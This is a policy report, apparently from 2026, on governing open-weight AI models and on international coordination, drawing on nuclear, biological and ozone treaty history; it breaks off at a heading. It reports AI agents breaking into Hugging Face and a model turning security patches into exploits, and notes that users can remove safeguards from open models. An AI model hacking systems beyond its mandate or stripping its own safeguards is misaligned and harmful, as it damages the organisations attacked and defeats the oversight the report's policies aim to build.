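Martin's account does not give the number of attacks or the share that used open models. Some of the attackers would probably have bought access to a closed model if nobody had published any weights. The trend is also very recent. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that as of 3 November experts had not yet observed a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered flaws. So Martin's account is good evidence that attackers use open models, but weak evidence of how much extra damage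 those models have caused.

Open models can still do harm. Good security practice could prevent nearly every attack the NCSC has seen, but many hospitals and small firms have neglected it for years. The NCSC's David Chismon expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term. The open models available this autumn were also well behind the frontier. In AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 kept pace with a leading closed model until about step 11 and then stalled. Its successors may get further, though AISI's networks had no defenders trying to stop the attack.

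All of this evidence concerns hacking. AISI cautions against drawing conclusions from it about other abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

### The case for openness

Anthropic's shutdown of Fable 5 in June is a strong argument for open models. A foreign hospital or ministry that relied on Fable 5 lost it because of an order from Washington. If it had been running an open model on its own computers, nobody could have switched that model off. According to AISI, users can also keep their data private, adapt an open model to their own work, and rely on it because its maker cannot change or retire it. Open models are the only way for a government without a frontier developer to get this independence, unless it can afford to train a model itself.

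Open models also serve people whom large companies ignore. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a broadcaster in northern New Zealand that is building speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. The licence keeps the recordings with the communities that provided them. Farmers in East Africa can point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis even without a signal. A Swiss public consortium has trained a national model and published the weights, data and code.

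Price matters too, especially in poorer countries. AISI estimated that one long attempt at its simulated attacks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model did worse than the others, but a school or a small business may not need the best model. Mozilla found that an open model scored two points below Fable 5 on a leading index, at 30 per cent of the price.

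Researchers can examine published weights directly, so they do not have to take the developer's word for how a model works. Some safety research, including part of AISI's, needs this access. However, Mozilla looked at sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires, so outsiders cannot check what the developers trained those models on.

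Defenders also benefit from downloadable models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. They could both be right, since Hugging Face has excellent engineers who can put a new model to work during an emergency, while most hospitals would have to wait for a supplier to do it.

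Open models limit the power of a few companies. If three or four firms had the only capable models, they could decide what everyone pays and what the models will discuss, and the governments that regulate those firms could cut off whole countries. Regulators can restrain some of this, but a regulator in Kenya or Chile has little power over a company in San Francisco. A free alternative gives customers in those countries some bargaining power.

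Most of these benefits would remain if a rule delayed only the most dangerous models. The Māori and cassava models could come out as usual, and the school could use last year's DeepSeek. The arguments about independence and power are harder to answer. A country that always gets the best models six months late would still depend on foreign companies to protect its networks during those six months.

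### China's two aims

China has more influence than the United States over what people can download. Removing every American open model from Raschka's comparison would leave the lag at 93 days, while removing every Chinese one could increase it to as much as 177.

In a speech in July 2026, Xi Jinping called on countries to "encourage open source and openness". Webster points out that Xi went on to ask for stronger awareness of risk and for measures against loss of control, though some observers took his call for openness as a decision to keep publishing weights whatever the risks. Chinese regulations also treat development and security as equally important. Webster thinks the government wants both and has not yet decided how to balance them.

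The Chinese government has had good reasons to let companies publish their models. Open models spread Chinese technology and help start-ups attract investors and staff. They also suit companies that have too few chips to serve millions of users while training the next model. And cheap Chinese models undercut the prices of large American companies, an effect that probably appeals to a government that resents American chip controls.

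Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would change Beijing's mind, because anyone who used an open model to organise a protest would still have to reach people through closely monitored Chinese platforms. A serious cyberattack on Chinese interests seems more likely to change it, since hackers can use a downloaded Chinese model against a Chinese hospital as easily as against an American one.

### Banning publication

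The US government debated a ban on open-weight models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla. That was probably wise for a country acting alone. A ban would have stopped Amazon from publishing its open model, Ergo, but the Chinese model Kimi would have stayed online. Attackers would have lost little, and American businesses that wanted an open model would have had to use a Chinese one.

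A ban that China joined would do much more. Webster thinks the Chinese government could certainly stop its companies from publishing weights. But the government would give up the influence that open models bring, and it would want something in return, perhaps chips or reliable access to American models. Developers in other countries could also keep publishing theirs, and nobody could recall the weights that people already have.

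Even a worldwide ban would sacrifice most of the independence, scrutiny and competition described above, including for models that pose no special danger. A narrower rule would have to distinguish dangerous models from the rest, which requires testing.

### Testing before release

In August 2026 Z.ai showed what a test before release might look like. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company warned that GLM-5.3 was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws. For that reason, it said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its safeguards. Two more weeks would lengthen a 93-day lag to 107 days. The gain is modest, but Z.ai accepted the delay in a very competitive market.

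Strengthening safeguards helps less with an open model because users can remove them. A useful test would therefore measure what the model can do without its safeguards, and a regulator would need the power to postpone publication if the results were alarming. Instead of banning the model permanently, the regulator could postpone its publication until software makers had fixed the flaws it could find.

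Regulators also need a way to decide which models to test, because thresholds for training compute miss many good open models. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations to train Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026. That is below the thresholds in the EU's AI Act and California's law. A rule based on tested ability would take more work, but it would cover models like this one.

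American policy has a similar gap. The Next Web says the White House's voluntary reviews reportedly do not cover open models so far. Review before release matters most for these models, because a developer can withdraw a closed model that turns out to be dangerous but cannot recall copies of an open model that people have already downloaded.

China already assesses many AI services, mostly for their content, before its public can use them. It could extend those checks to hacking and biology risks before a developer publishes a model's weights. This would fit both of Beijing's aims better than a ban, because most models would still be released. The main difficulty for other countries would be trusting the results. A realistic subject for the new US–China dialogue might be a joint list of tests that each government would run on its own developers' models.

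### Licensing the export of weights

China has begun to build an export control system for AI that is gentler than many people expected. In early July, officials talked with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access to the country's best models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). Policy analysts warned at the time that the rules might soon change, according to Shen's *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (2026).

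The draft that followed on 16 October would add 23 AI technologies to China's list of restricted and prohibited exports but leave most AI free to export. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) says the commerce ministry promised simplified licensing for open-source technology and excluded anything already public from the controls. The draft also exempts foreigners who use a Chinese model through a website or app. This last exemption makes sense for safety as well as trade, because the developer keeps control of a model it runs itself.

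Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, describes three criteria for large models:

- training that used more than 10²⁶ calculations;
- more than 2 trillion parameters;
- ability that ranks in the global top ten.

The last criterion could matter most for open models. On an index that Mozilla cites, the top four models in the world on 1 September 2026 were closed and the next four were open. A ranking can include a model trained so efficiently that it falls below a computation threshold. But a ranking is relative, so a dangerous model could drop out of the top ten because ten better ones had appeared.

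The draft would ban the export of models trained on China's "core data" and of agents built mainly for defence or critical infrastructure. These bans protect Chinese secrets more than they protect foreigners. The ministry also mentioned the danger of AI that writes and modifies malicious software by itself, and agents above a certain level of performance would face restrictions. Beijing could use these rules to stop a dangerous release, but so far it has used them to approve releases. Within a week of the announcement, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights".

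With an ordinary export licence, an official can let a company sell a machine tool to Germany but not to North Korea. Published model weights reach both countries within minutes, so an official licensing their publication has to decide whether the whole world should have them. Checking the destination therefore adds almost nothing, and the official needs a test of what the model can do.

### Duties on hosts and cloud providers

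The best open models need expensive hardware, so many people rent it or pay a company to run the model for them. Governments could require these companies to check who their customers are, watch for abuse and refuse to run a model that a regulator has found too dangerous. Sites such as Hugging Face could also take down the model's weights. Copies would survive elsewhere, but fewer casual users would find them.

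Attackers would be hard to spot from their bills. At AISI's estimate of $1.19 per attempt with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a thousand attempts would cost less than $1,200, an ordinary expense for a small business. So the host would have to examine customers' requests, at least with automatic filters. Many customers choose open models because they don't want anyone to see those requests. Governments could limit the loss of privacy by requiring filters only for the few models with dangerous abilities.

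China already does much of this at home. Webster describes its rules for AI services hosted in the country as unusually well developed, and people there have to prove their identity to get online. Those rules don't apply to someone who rents a server in another country to run a Chinese model. Beijing could ask Chinese cloud companies to apply similar checks abroad, but customers might then suspect the companies of political censorship, and attackers could move to a host with weaker checks.

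Duties on hosts would also become less effective as each ability spread to cheaper machines. Epoch AI found in 2025 that people could run models with a given level of ability on a home computer about a year after that level first appeared. If that still holds, these duties could delay misuse by some months, which is useful if defenders use the time well.

### Preparing before the ability spreads

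Improving defences is the only one of these policies that works even if every other country keeps publishing weights. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, urged organisations to prepare for AI-assisted attacks. Uren (2026) reads this as an admission that governments can no longer keep powerful hacking abilities from malicious users. Even if that is true, there is still reason to delay a dangerous release, since every extra month lets more organisations prepare.

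Software makers are already finding far more flaws. The head of the NCSC said in November that the developers of Linux, the operating system that runs most of the world's servers, had repaired more than a thousand in one month. But a repair protects only the people who install it, and publishing it can show attackers where the flaw was. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. Defenders may have only days to respond to flaws like these, however far open models lag behind closed ones.

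Governments could therefore do the most good by shortening the time between finding a flaw and protecting every user from it. In December, the NCSC advised organisations to connect fewer systems to the internet and install patches within hours. A large bank can follow that advice, but a rural clinic with one part-time technician probably can't. Governments could pay for organisations like the clinic to move to services that update themselves, and could require manufacturers to keep supplying patches for older equipment.

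China has the same interest in this work. According to AsiaOne, the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos worried Beijing and prompted Chinese companies to seek their own versions. The two governments could use their new channel to warn each other about software flaws that open models had learned to exploit, without first agreeing on whether anyone should publish weights. Each would have to trust the other not to use the warnings for an attack, so they would probably start with flaws that software makers had already fixed.

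This approach is much less useful against biological weapons, because a lag of three to seven months might end before the first doses of a new vaccine arrived. Testing before release therefore matters most for models with advanced biological abilities. A regulator would have good reason to keep the weights of these models private until defences exist, even if that takes years.

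## What do earlier efforts to control dangerous technologies show?

Governments banned the use of germ weapons in war in 1925, have argued about how to control nuclear technology since 1945, and have almost ended production of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Their negotiators faced problems that AI negotiators would recognise, such as distrustful rivals, secret cheating and technologies with peaceful uses that nobody wanted to lose.

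### The Baruch Plan: who gives up what first?

In early 1946, only the United States had atomic bombs. A committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, with the physicist Robert Oppenheimer as its main technical adviser, proposed an international Atomic Development Authority. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) explains that the authority would have owned every uranium mine in the world, controlled all work that could lead to weapons, and licensed countries to use nuclear energy peacefully. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) adds that the committee wanted to spread the authority's plants across several countries so that no country would hold all of them if the arrangement collapsed. Plan A's data centres in Mongolia and Canada would serve a similar purpose.

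President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the proposal to the United Nations. Baruch made it much tougher, demanding "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators and seeking to stop the Soviet Union from vetoing that punishment in the Security Council. The first step would be a survey of Soviet resources, and the United States would give up its bombs only later. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, objected that the Soviets had only two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of their uranium supplies and of their scientific progress, and that Washington was asking them to give up both before it decided whether to continue negotiating.

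The Soviet counterproposal reversed the order, requiring everyone to destroy their bombs within three months, before there was a reliable way to check that nobody was building new ones. In December the UN's atomic energy commission backed Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the plan. Stalin was committed to building his own bomb and did not want foreign inspectors in the country. Many American officials expected their monopoly to last for years, so they saw little reason to give it up. It ended in August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested a bomb. The quarrel over the veto mattered less than it seemed to, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could respond regardless of what the Security Council decided. The order of the steps was a more serious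 problem, since whoever disclosed or disarmed first would be exposed if the other side backed out.

Both AI plans avoid Baruch's mistake by having the two governments declare their chips at about the same time. But a country with few large data centres may still lose more by revealing them than one with many, because a rival could disable them all more easily.

The 1946 committee also made two technical errors. It thought uranium was rare enough to control at the mine, but by the 1950s prospectors had found far more. It also planned to supply power stations with material "denatured" so that nobody could use it in a bomb, but denaturing cannot do this. An AI agreement that relies on today's chip supply risks repeating the first error. ASML's monopoly on the most advanced chip-printing machines is a narrower bottleneck than uranium was, but it will last only until someone else learns to make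 them.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty: unequal terms can last

The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, has a much smaller job than the authority planned in 1946. It inspects nuclear sites but does not own the world's mines or reactors. Since 1970 its inspectors have supported the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which now has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026). The treaty lets five countries keep nuclear weapons as long as they pursue disarmament. The other members promise never to acquire any and can get help with peaceful nuclear technology in return.

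President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is only one reason the number stayed low, since many countries also relied on American or Soviet protection. But the treaty shows that most governments will accept unequal terms if they get enough in return, and a promise that its neighbours won't build a bomb is valuable to a country without one.

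The inequality still causes resentment. In May 2026 the treaty's five-yearly review ended without an agreed statement for the third time in a row. The review's president called the outcome "disastrous for this regime", according to Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) mainly blames a dispute over Iran. The Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) also criticises the "intransigence" of the five nuclear-armed states. But the treaty remains in force, because its obligations do not depend on a successful conference.

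Scher and colleagues' draft AI agreement would be similarly unequal, because the United States and China would control its council. Other countries might accept this if they shared in the benefits, but they could misuse the technology they received. In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful research. Plan A would give other countries a large share of the world's compute, and they could use the same chips to train a banned model if the deal failed.

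### The Biological Weapons Convention: a promise without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans countries from developing, making or stockpiling germ weapons, but it has no system for checking that they comply. The Soviet Union helped to sponsor the treaty and then greatly expanded its own secret programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat.

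Western governments suspected the truth but learned the scale of the programme only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected to Britain. By then the treaty had been in force for 14 years. A warning that late would be useless in an AI pause like the one Gan models, which leaves only months to respond.

Inspections would also have helped the side that kept its promise. Ken Alibek, another Soviet scientist who defected, said he had believed the United States had a secret programme too. The Americans had ended theirs but had no accepted way to prove it. Negotiators later drafted an inspection system, which the US government rejected in 2001, partly because inspectors might have learned the secrets of its drug companies and its research into defences. AI developers could raise the same objection.

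### The Montreal Protocol: making it pay to join

The most successful of these agreements limits chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once used in refrigerators and spray cans, and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, members agreed to cut production and to stop trading in these chemicals with countries outside the agreement, so a country that didn't join would lose customers and suppliers. Developing countries got ten more years to comply, and from 1991 richer members paid the extra costs of switching. Every member of the United Nations has since joined, and production of the chemicals has fallen by about 99 per cent.

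Substitutes made it much easier to phase out CFCs. DuPont, the largest producer, could stop selling CFCs and sell their replacements instead. Cheating could also be detected from far away by sampling the air, which would not work for a secret AI training run. In 2018 scientists noticed from air samples that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the authorities acted.

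The draft AI agreement copies the trade measure by denying chips to countries that stay out, and Plan A copies the payments by sharing wealth. But neither offers an equally good substitute. A refrigerator keeps food just as cold with a different gas, but a company that gives up its next model has to make do with the current one.

### How does AI compare on paper?

Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, compares AI with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons on eight dimensions. The first version, in December 2025, found AI harder to govern on all eight. The revised version of November 2026 says "most". Its judgements, slightly shortened, are these:

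| Dimension | Chemical and biological weapons | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic value | Limited, mainly military | High, military | Extreme, military and economic |
| Military and economic motives | Mainly military; large civil industries | Mainly military; civil power industry | Both |
| Separating civil from military work | Possible to a limited degree | Possible to a limited degree | Not possible |
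| Verification | Chemical: inspections; biological: none | Inspectors can observe materials | Software hard to observe; large-scale compute partly observable |
| Reputation | Taboo | Stigma and prestige | Prestige |
| Substitutes | Conventional weapons | Partial | None |
| Barriers to entry | Moderate | Very high | High at the frontier; lower for copying and using models |
| Time available | Decades before a full treaty | Decades before a full treaty | Possibly less (a conjecture) |

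Observability matters because nobody will keep a promise for long if rivals can break it unnoticed. The 2025 version called AI "unobservable", which was an overstatement, because inspectors could track new chips and find large data centres. The new wording is better, but it fits only large training runs. A small research team or a stolen copy of a model's weights is about as hard to find as a germ laboratory. The table also groups chemical and biological weapons in one column, which obscures that AI can be easier to observe than biological weapons, since a biological weapons programme may need no rare equipment.

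High barriers to entry limit the number of parties that have to agree. In 2025 Dasdan called AI's barriers "low", but that was wrong for frontier models, which hardly anyone could afford to train. Still, AI's barriers fall much faster than nuclear ones, because better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability, while the amount of enriched uranium in a bomb has changed little by comparison. Unlike a bomb, an AI model can also be downloaded.

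A government gives up a weapon more readily if something else will do the job. Armies could abandon poison gas because they had artillery. Dasdan finds no close substitute for AI, but that is too strong if the question is whether to limit new frontier models, because the draft agreement would let people keep using existing AI. Today's models are a poor substitute only for someone whose rival has better ones, so they can fill this role if the limit applies to both.

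Prestige is the least fixed of the eight. Leading in AI now brings admiration and using poison gas brings disgrace, but that disgrace grew along with the treaties against it. Summerscales notes that armies largely disregarded an 1899 ban on gas projectiles. The experience of the First World War gave the 1925 ban much more force, and the major powers mostly refrained from using gas in the Second.

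The count of eight also overstates the case against AI, because the first three rows all describe one fact, that the same technology makes a country richer and stronger. That fact is very important, and Dasdan considers it the main barrier, but counting it three times weakens the claim of "most". Dasdan also says the scores are one author's judgement, not measurements.

### What an analogy can prove

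The START inspections show that nuclear rivals can let each other's officers into their missile bases, and the Montreal Protocol shows that governments can phase out a profitable product worldwide, but neither shows how likely a similar outcome is for AI. There are so few cases, and they differ in so many ways, that nobody can be sure which difference mattered. People who base their expectations for AI on the Montreal Protocol will probably be too hopeful, while those who base them on the Soviet germ programme will probably be too gloomy.

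Zaidi and Dafoe therefore focus on how officials made their decisions in 1946 and put less weight on the plan's failure. They also list ways in which AI differs from the atomic bomb. Private companies lead AI development. Once a country can strike back after any nuclear attack, more bombs add little, but there is no obvious point at which better AI stops being useful. Everybody in 1946 had seen what happened to Hiroshima, while the worst dangers of AI are still theoretical. But some differences help, because today's great powers know more about each other and have more in common than the United States and the Soviet Union did.

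### Does it take a disaster?

If people must see a danger before they will act, an AI agreement may have to wait for a catastrophe. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), published in March by the think tank Chatham House, makes roughly this argument. It says current incentives make binding coordination "close to impossible". The United States sees no reason to restrain its companies by treaty when it could regulate them at home. China cannot accept outsiders examining its models and training methods. Other countries want access to AI more than they want strict rules.

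A crisis could change this by making inaction more damaging than cooperation. Leaders would have to decide quickly, and opponents would find it harder to block them, at least until public attention moved on. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident of April 1986, governments on both sides of the Cold War agreed on binding conventions. After the financial crisis of 2008, governments created the Financial Stability Board to watch for dangers to the world's banks and agreed on the Basel III rules, which require banks to hold more capital.

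Some crises lead to few lasting rules. Covid-19 killed at least 7 million people by official counts and probably about 19 to 36 million in all, but governments blamed each other and built little that would help in the next emergency. The WannaCry attack of 2017 infected more than 200,000 computers in a day. Britain reorganised its cyber defences afterwards, but little new international governance followed. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules if its cause is clear, it hurts all the major powers equally, it falls in a field with trusted experts, and suitable institutions already exist.

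Even a successful response can be narrow. Within five months of Chernobyl, governments adopted one convention on warning other countries about accidents and another on sending help, but neither set standards for reactors. A convention on safety followed in 1994, and it relies on countries reviewing each other's reports. Haste causes different problems. The US Congress passed the Patriot Act within seven weeks of the September 2001 attacks, and the government used it to collect Americans' phone records in bulk until Congress ended the practice in 2015.

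Wilkinson and colleagues propose drafting treaties in advance to reduce this danger. They point to the 2016 Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol, which limits some of the gases that replaced CFCs, because those gases warm the climate. American officials had a full draft ready years before enough countries supported it. Scher and colleagues have already written a draft treaty for AI. But a frightened government might adopt all of it, including its ban on some kinds of research, without asking whether every part was necessary.

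The older cases also count against relying on a crisis to bring about agreement. The Baruch Plan failed even though it followed the worst war in history and the destruction of two cities. Zaidi and Dafoe think the shock made radical proposals respectable, but it did not make Washington and Moscow trust each other. Shocks can also speed up a race, as when the Soviet bomb test of 1949 spurred the United States to develop the far more powerful hydrogen bomb. The Montreal Protocol came before any comparable disaster. The 1985 report of a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica alarmed people, but negotiators had already begun work and could act on a forecast.

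### Were the incidents of 2026 such a crisis?

The AI incidents of 2026 are a weak crisis by the standards of Wilkinson and colleagues. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the damage fell mostly on one company. The recent rise in AI-assisted attacks affects more people, but a government can respond by telling organisations to improve their ordinary security, without limiting AI. No incident has hurt the United States and China equally, and the two countries have no shared institution with authority over AI.

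The export controls that led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone in June were the year's clearest emergency measure, but they were hasty and did nothing about other developers' models.

Governments and companies have since made several broader promises. One step in the White House accord is meant to stop models from hacking into other systems, as OpenAI's agents did in July. The US–China channel and the Paris Call both deal with incidents. The timing suggests that the incidents had some influence, though the governments also had other reasons to act.

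These promises resemble the first Chernobyl convention more than a limit on development, since they are mostly about detecting problems and reporting them to others. They are also weaker, because the convention bound its members and described the kind of accident they had to report, while the United States and China have not publicly said what counts as an AI incident.

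## Would several policies, or none, work better than one?

The promises that followed the incidents of 2026 came from different groups of governments and companies, and nobody has authority over all of these groups. That may not matter if most of the harm AI does is local and repairable. But if one careless developer or state can harm everyone, rules that cover nearly all of them may achieve very little.

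### The case for a central authority

Bostrom, who proposed differential technological development in 2002, later made one of the best-known arguments for central authority. His paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put one back. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial technologies, and grey ones, which are harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

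Bostrom's main example is a world where an atomic bomb needed only a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. In that world, governments could have closed every physics department, but students would have guessed why, and nobody could have collected all the world's glass. Bostrom expects that extortionists, nihilists and people who just wanted to see what would happen would have destroyed many cities.

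The general argument has five premises:

1. Technology keeps advancing, and nobody can uninvent what others have learned.
2. At some point it will make mass destruction easy for small groups, or tempting for powerful states, or it will give millions of people a reason to do small harms that add up to a disaster.
3. People have very different motives. Most are self-interested in ordinary ways, but a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.
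4. States cannot reliably stop every individual who wants to break the law.
5. No institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.

Bostrom calls the combination of the last three the "semi-anarchic default condition". He hypothesizes that if technology keeps developing, devastation will at some point become extremely likely unless the world leaves that condition. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade.

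The second premise is the least certain. Bostrom leaves it open whether the urn contains a black ball, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it doesn't. The third and fourth are much easier to accept. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would cause mass destruction if it were easy, which would be over 8,000 people today. If each of 200 groups could release a deadly virus and had a 1 per cent chance of doing so, there would be an 87 per cent chance that at least one would. Persuading half of them to give up the ability would reduce that chance to only 63 per cent.

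Bostrom thinks scattered governance would fail. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, everyone would be exposed if even one government refused to watch its laboratories closely, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy. He also doesn't expect governments to improvise a solution in time. The superpowers have known for decades that they might destroy each other by accident, and they still have enough nuclear weapons to do it. A dangerous discovery in biology might leave only days to respond.

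Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, had already described the most complete remedy, a singleton. This is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to defeat any threat to its supremacy and to control matters such as taxation and territory. It could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine or even a moral code that everyone enforced. People in it might live as differently from one another as people in a liberal democracy do. All singletons can solve global coordination problems such as arms races.

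An AI treaty would fall far short of creating a singleton. Under the draft agreement, for instance, the United States and China would keep their armies, and each could block the council's decisions. But Bostrom's argument seems to require a body that could force any state to comply, and such a body would need some of a singleton's power.

### When the authority is the danger

Bostrom also notes that when a country adopts a ruinous policy today, other countries can overtake it, its people can leave, and its reformers can point to neighbours who do better. None of this would be possible if one bad government ruled everywhere. An ideology or special interest that captured that government might never allow the experiments that would reveal a better way, and good enough surveillance could make its rule permanent. Dictators have also needed soldiers and officials to obey them, and many regimes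 have ended when those people refused. AI that did their work would remove that check.

A well-meaning authority could make the same mistake everywhere at once. Suppose a world regulator approved one method of aligning AI and required every developer to use it. If the method had a hidden flaw, every frontier model would share it, and there would be no differently trained models to compare them with.

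Stopping every dangerous individual might take surveillance that could be extreme. To show what it might involve, Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a neck tag with cameras and microphones, AI watches the recordings, and officers step in when something looks suspicious. He calculates that it would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1 per cent of the world's output. He also says that building it would risk "turnkey totalitarianism" even if governments left it switched off.

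One reply is to give the authority a narrow mandate. Bostrom's argument supports policing only what nearly everyone condemns and settling only disputes that could end in devastation. The authority would not need power over trade, speech or most uses of AI. But someone has to decide what counts as a potential catastrophe, and officials tend to stretch emergency powers, as the US government did with the Patriot Act.

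Another option is to divide the power. Bostrom suggests requiring several independent parties to consent before a surveillance system can operate, and letting each official see only what the task requires. Suppose three bodies must agree, and each has a 10 per cent chance of falling into the wrong hands. If the risks are independent, the chance that all three do is 0.1 per cent. But if each also has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly refusing a justified request, the system will fail to act on about 27 per cent of such requests. Dividing power therefore reduces the risk of abuse but increases the risk of failing to act, and in Bostrom's worst cases a single such failure is fatal.

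Bostrom also recommends starting with partial measures, such as having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that laboratories don't need their own machines. A register of large stocks of AI chips would be a similar measure, and neither requires anyone to wear a camera. He warns that partial measures cover only some dangers and may not last, but they avoid most of the risk of tyranny. His argument supports strict control of a few dangerous inputs much more convincingly than it supports a world government, and he doesn't claim to have shown that the benefits of either outweigh the drawbacks.

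### Many institutions with nobody in charge

Most specialists in international institutions expect something looser than a single policy. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicts a regime complex, a set of overlapping institutions with no single authority above them. Climate policy already works this way, with a UN treaty, a scientific panel, several funds, development banks and a coalition of cities, none of which can give orders to the rest.

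The paper gives three reasons why this suits AI. Governments need to understand the science, set standards, share the benefits and protect international security, all at once. They can choose different members for each of these jobs, so that every country helps to assess the science while a smaller group with the relevant technology negotiates about weapons. And they can begin with informal agreements instead of waiting years for a treaty.

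Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, make a similar case by comparing AI governance to the internet. If one institution fails, another may be able to do its work, just as data takes another route when a cable fails. Some efforts will overlap, but Kerry and colleagues see the duplication as a set of natural experiments that reveal which rules work. No central body governs the internet, and the organisation that manages its domain names answers to users, companies and governments.

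An important weakness of the comparison with the internet is that a developer may gain customers by ignoring a common safety rule, whereas network operators follow common technical standards because they would otherwise lose their connection. Kerry and colleagues concede that the internet's engineers had to add security and privacy later, and that no broad agreement on military AI is possible until the United States and China agree.

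The political economist Elinor Ostrom provided much of the theory behind such arrangements. She won a Nobel prize in 2009 for work that included studies of how fishermen and farmers manage shared waters without a central government. Polycentric governance, as she called it, has many centres of authority at different scales, each with some freedom to make its own rules. Its supporters argue that it lets people start work before a global deal exists, try different policies and copy the ones that succeed. But a secret AI project is harder to monitor than a shared fishery, where people can often see each other's boats.

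Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, looked at the history of other international institutions to compare the two approaches:

| | One central institution | Many institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Slow to set up | Small, like-minded groups can start sooner |
| Cost | One staff and one set of meetings | Repeated work, meetings and reports |
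| Participation | Easier for poor countries to attend, but strict rules may keep powerful states out | Powerful states can join the parts they accept, but poor countries and charities may miss meetings |
| Forum shopping (choosing the institution that suits you best) | A well-designed body can deter it | Easy, especially for powerful states |
| Adaptability | Hard to reform, and everything fails together | Some parts can fail while others improve, but gaps may last for decades |

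Trade talks show how having more parties slows negotiations. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on cutting tariffs by 26 per cent. The round that began in 1986 had 125 parties and took 91 months to agree on a 38 per cent cut. If AI negotiations took that long, developers would release several generations of models before the parties reached an agreement.

Separate institutions can also work against each other. The Montreal Protocol encouraged companies to replace CFCs with gases that warm the climate. Governments agreed to fix this only in the Kigali Amendment, nearly three decades later.

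Forum shopping has helped both strong and weak parties. Rich countries moved talks about patents and copyright out of a UN body that favoured developing countries, first to one that suited rich countries better and then to the World Trade Organization (WTO). Campaigners against landmines left a stalled negotiation and got a ban through a new one. The same tactic might produce a treaty on autonomous weapons, but perhaps without the countries that have the best autonomous weapons.

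The WTO is the strongest example in favor of a central body. Its rules carry so much weight that environmental negotiators have avoided trade restrictions for fear of breaking them. But the WTO also shows that one member can disable part of such a body. The United States stopped its appeals court from working in December 2019 by blocking the appointment of new judges.

Cihon and colleagues conclude that the design of institutions matters more than their number, and that a bad central body could be worse than none because it would make a better one harder to establish. They recommend watching whether existing institutions contradict each other, coordinate their work and fill gaps. As of late 2026, many institutions have taken up outside testing and incident reporting, which place little burden on developers, but none has limited the pace of development for everyone, which is the largest gap.

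### Relying on competition, courts and engineers

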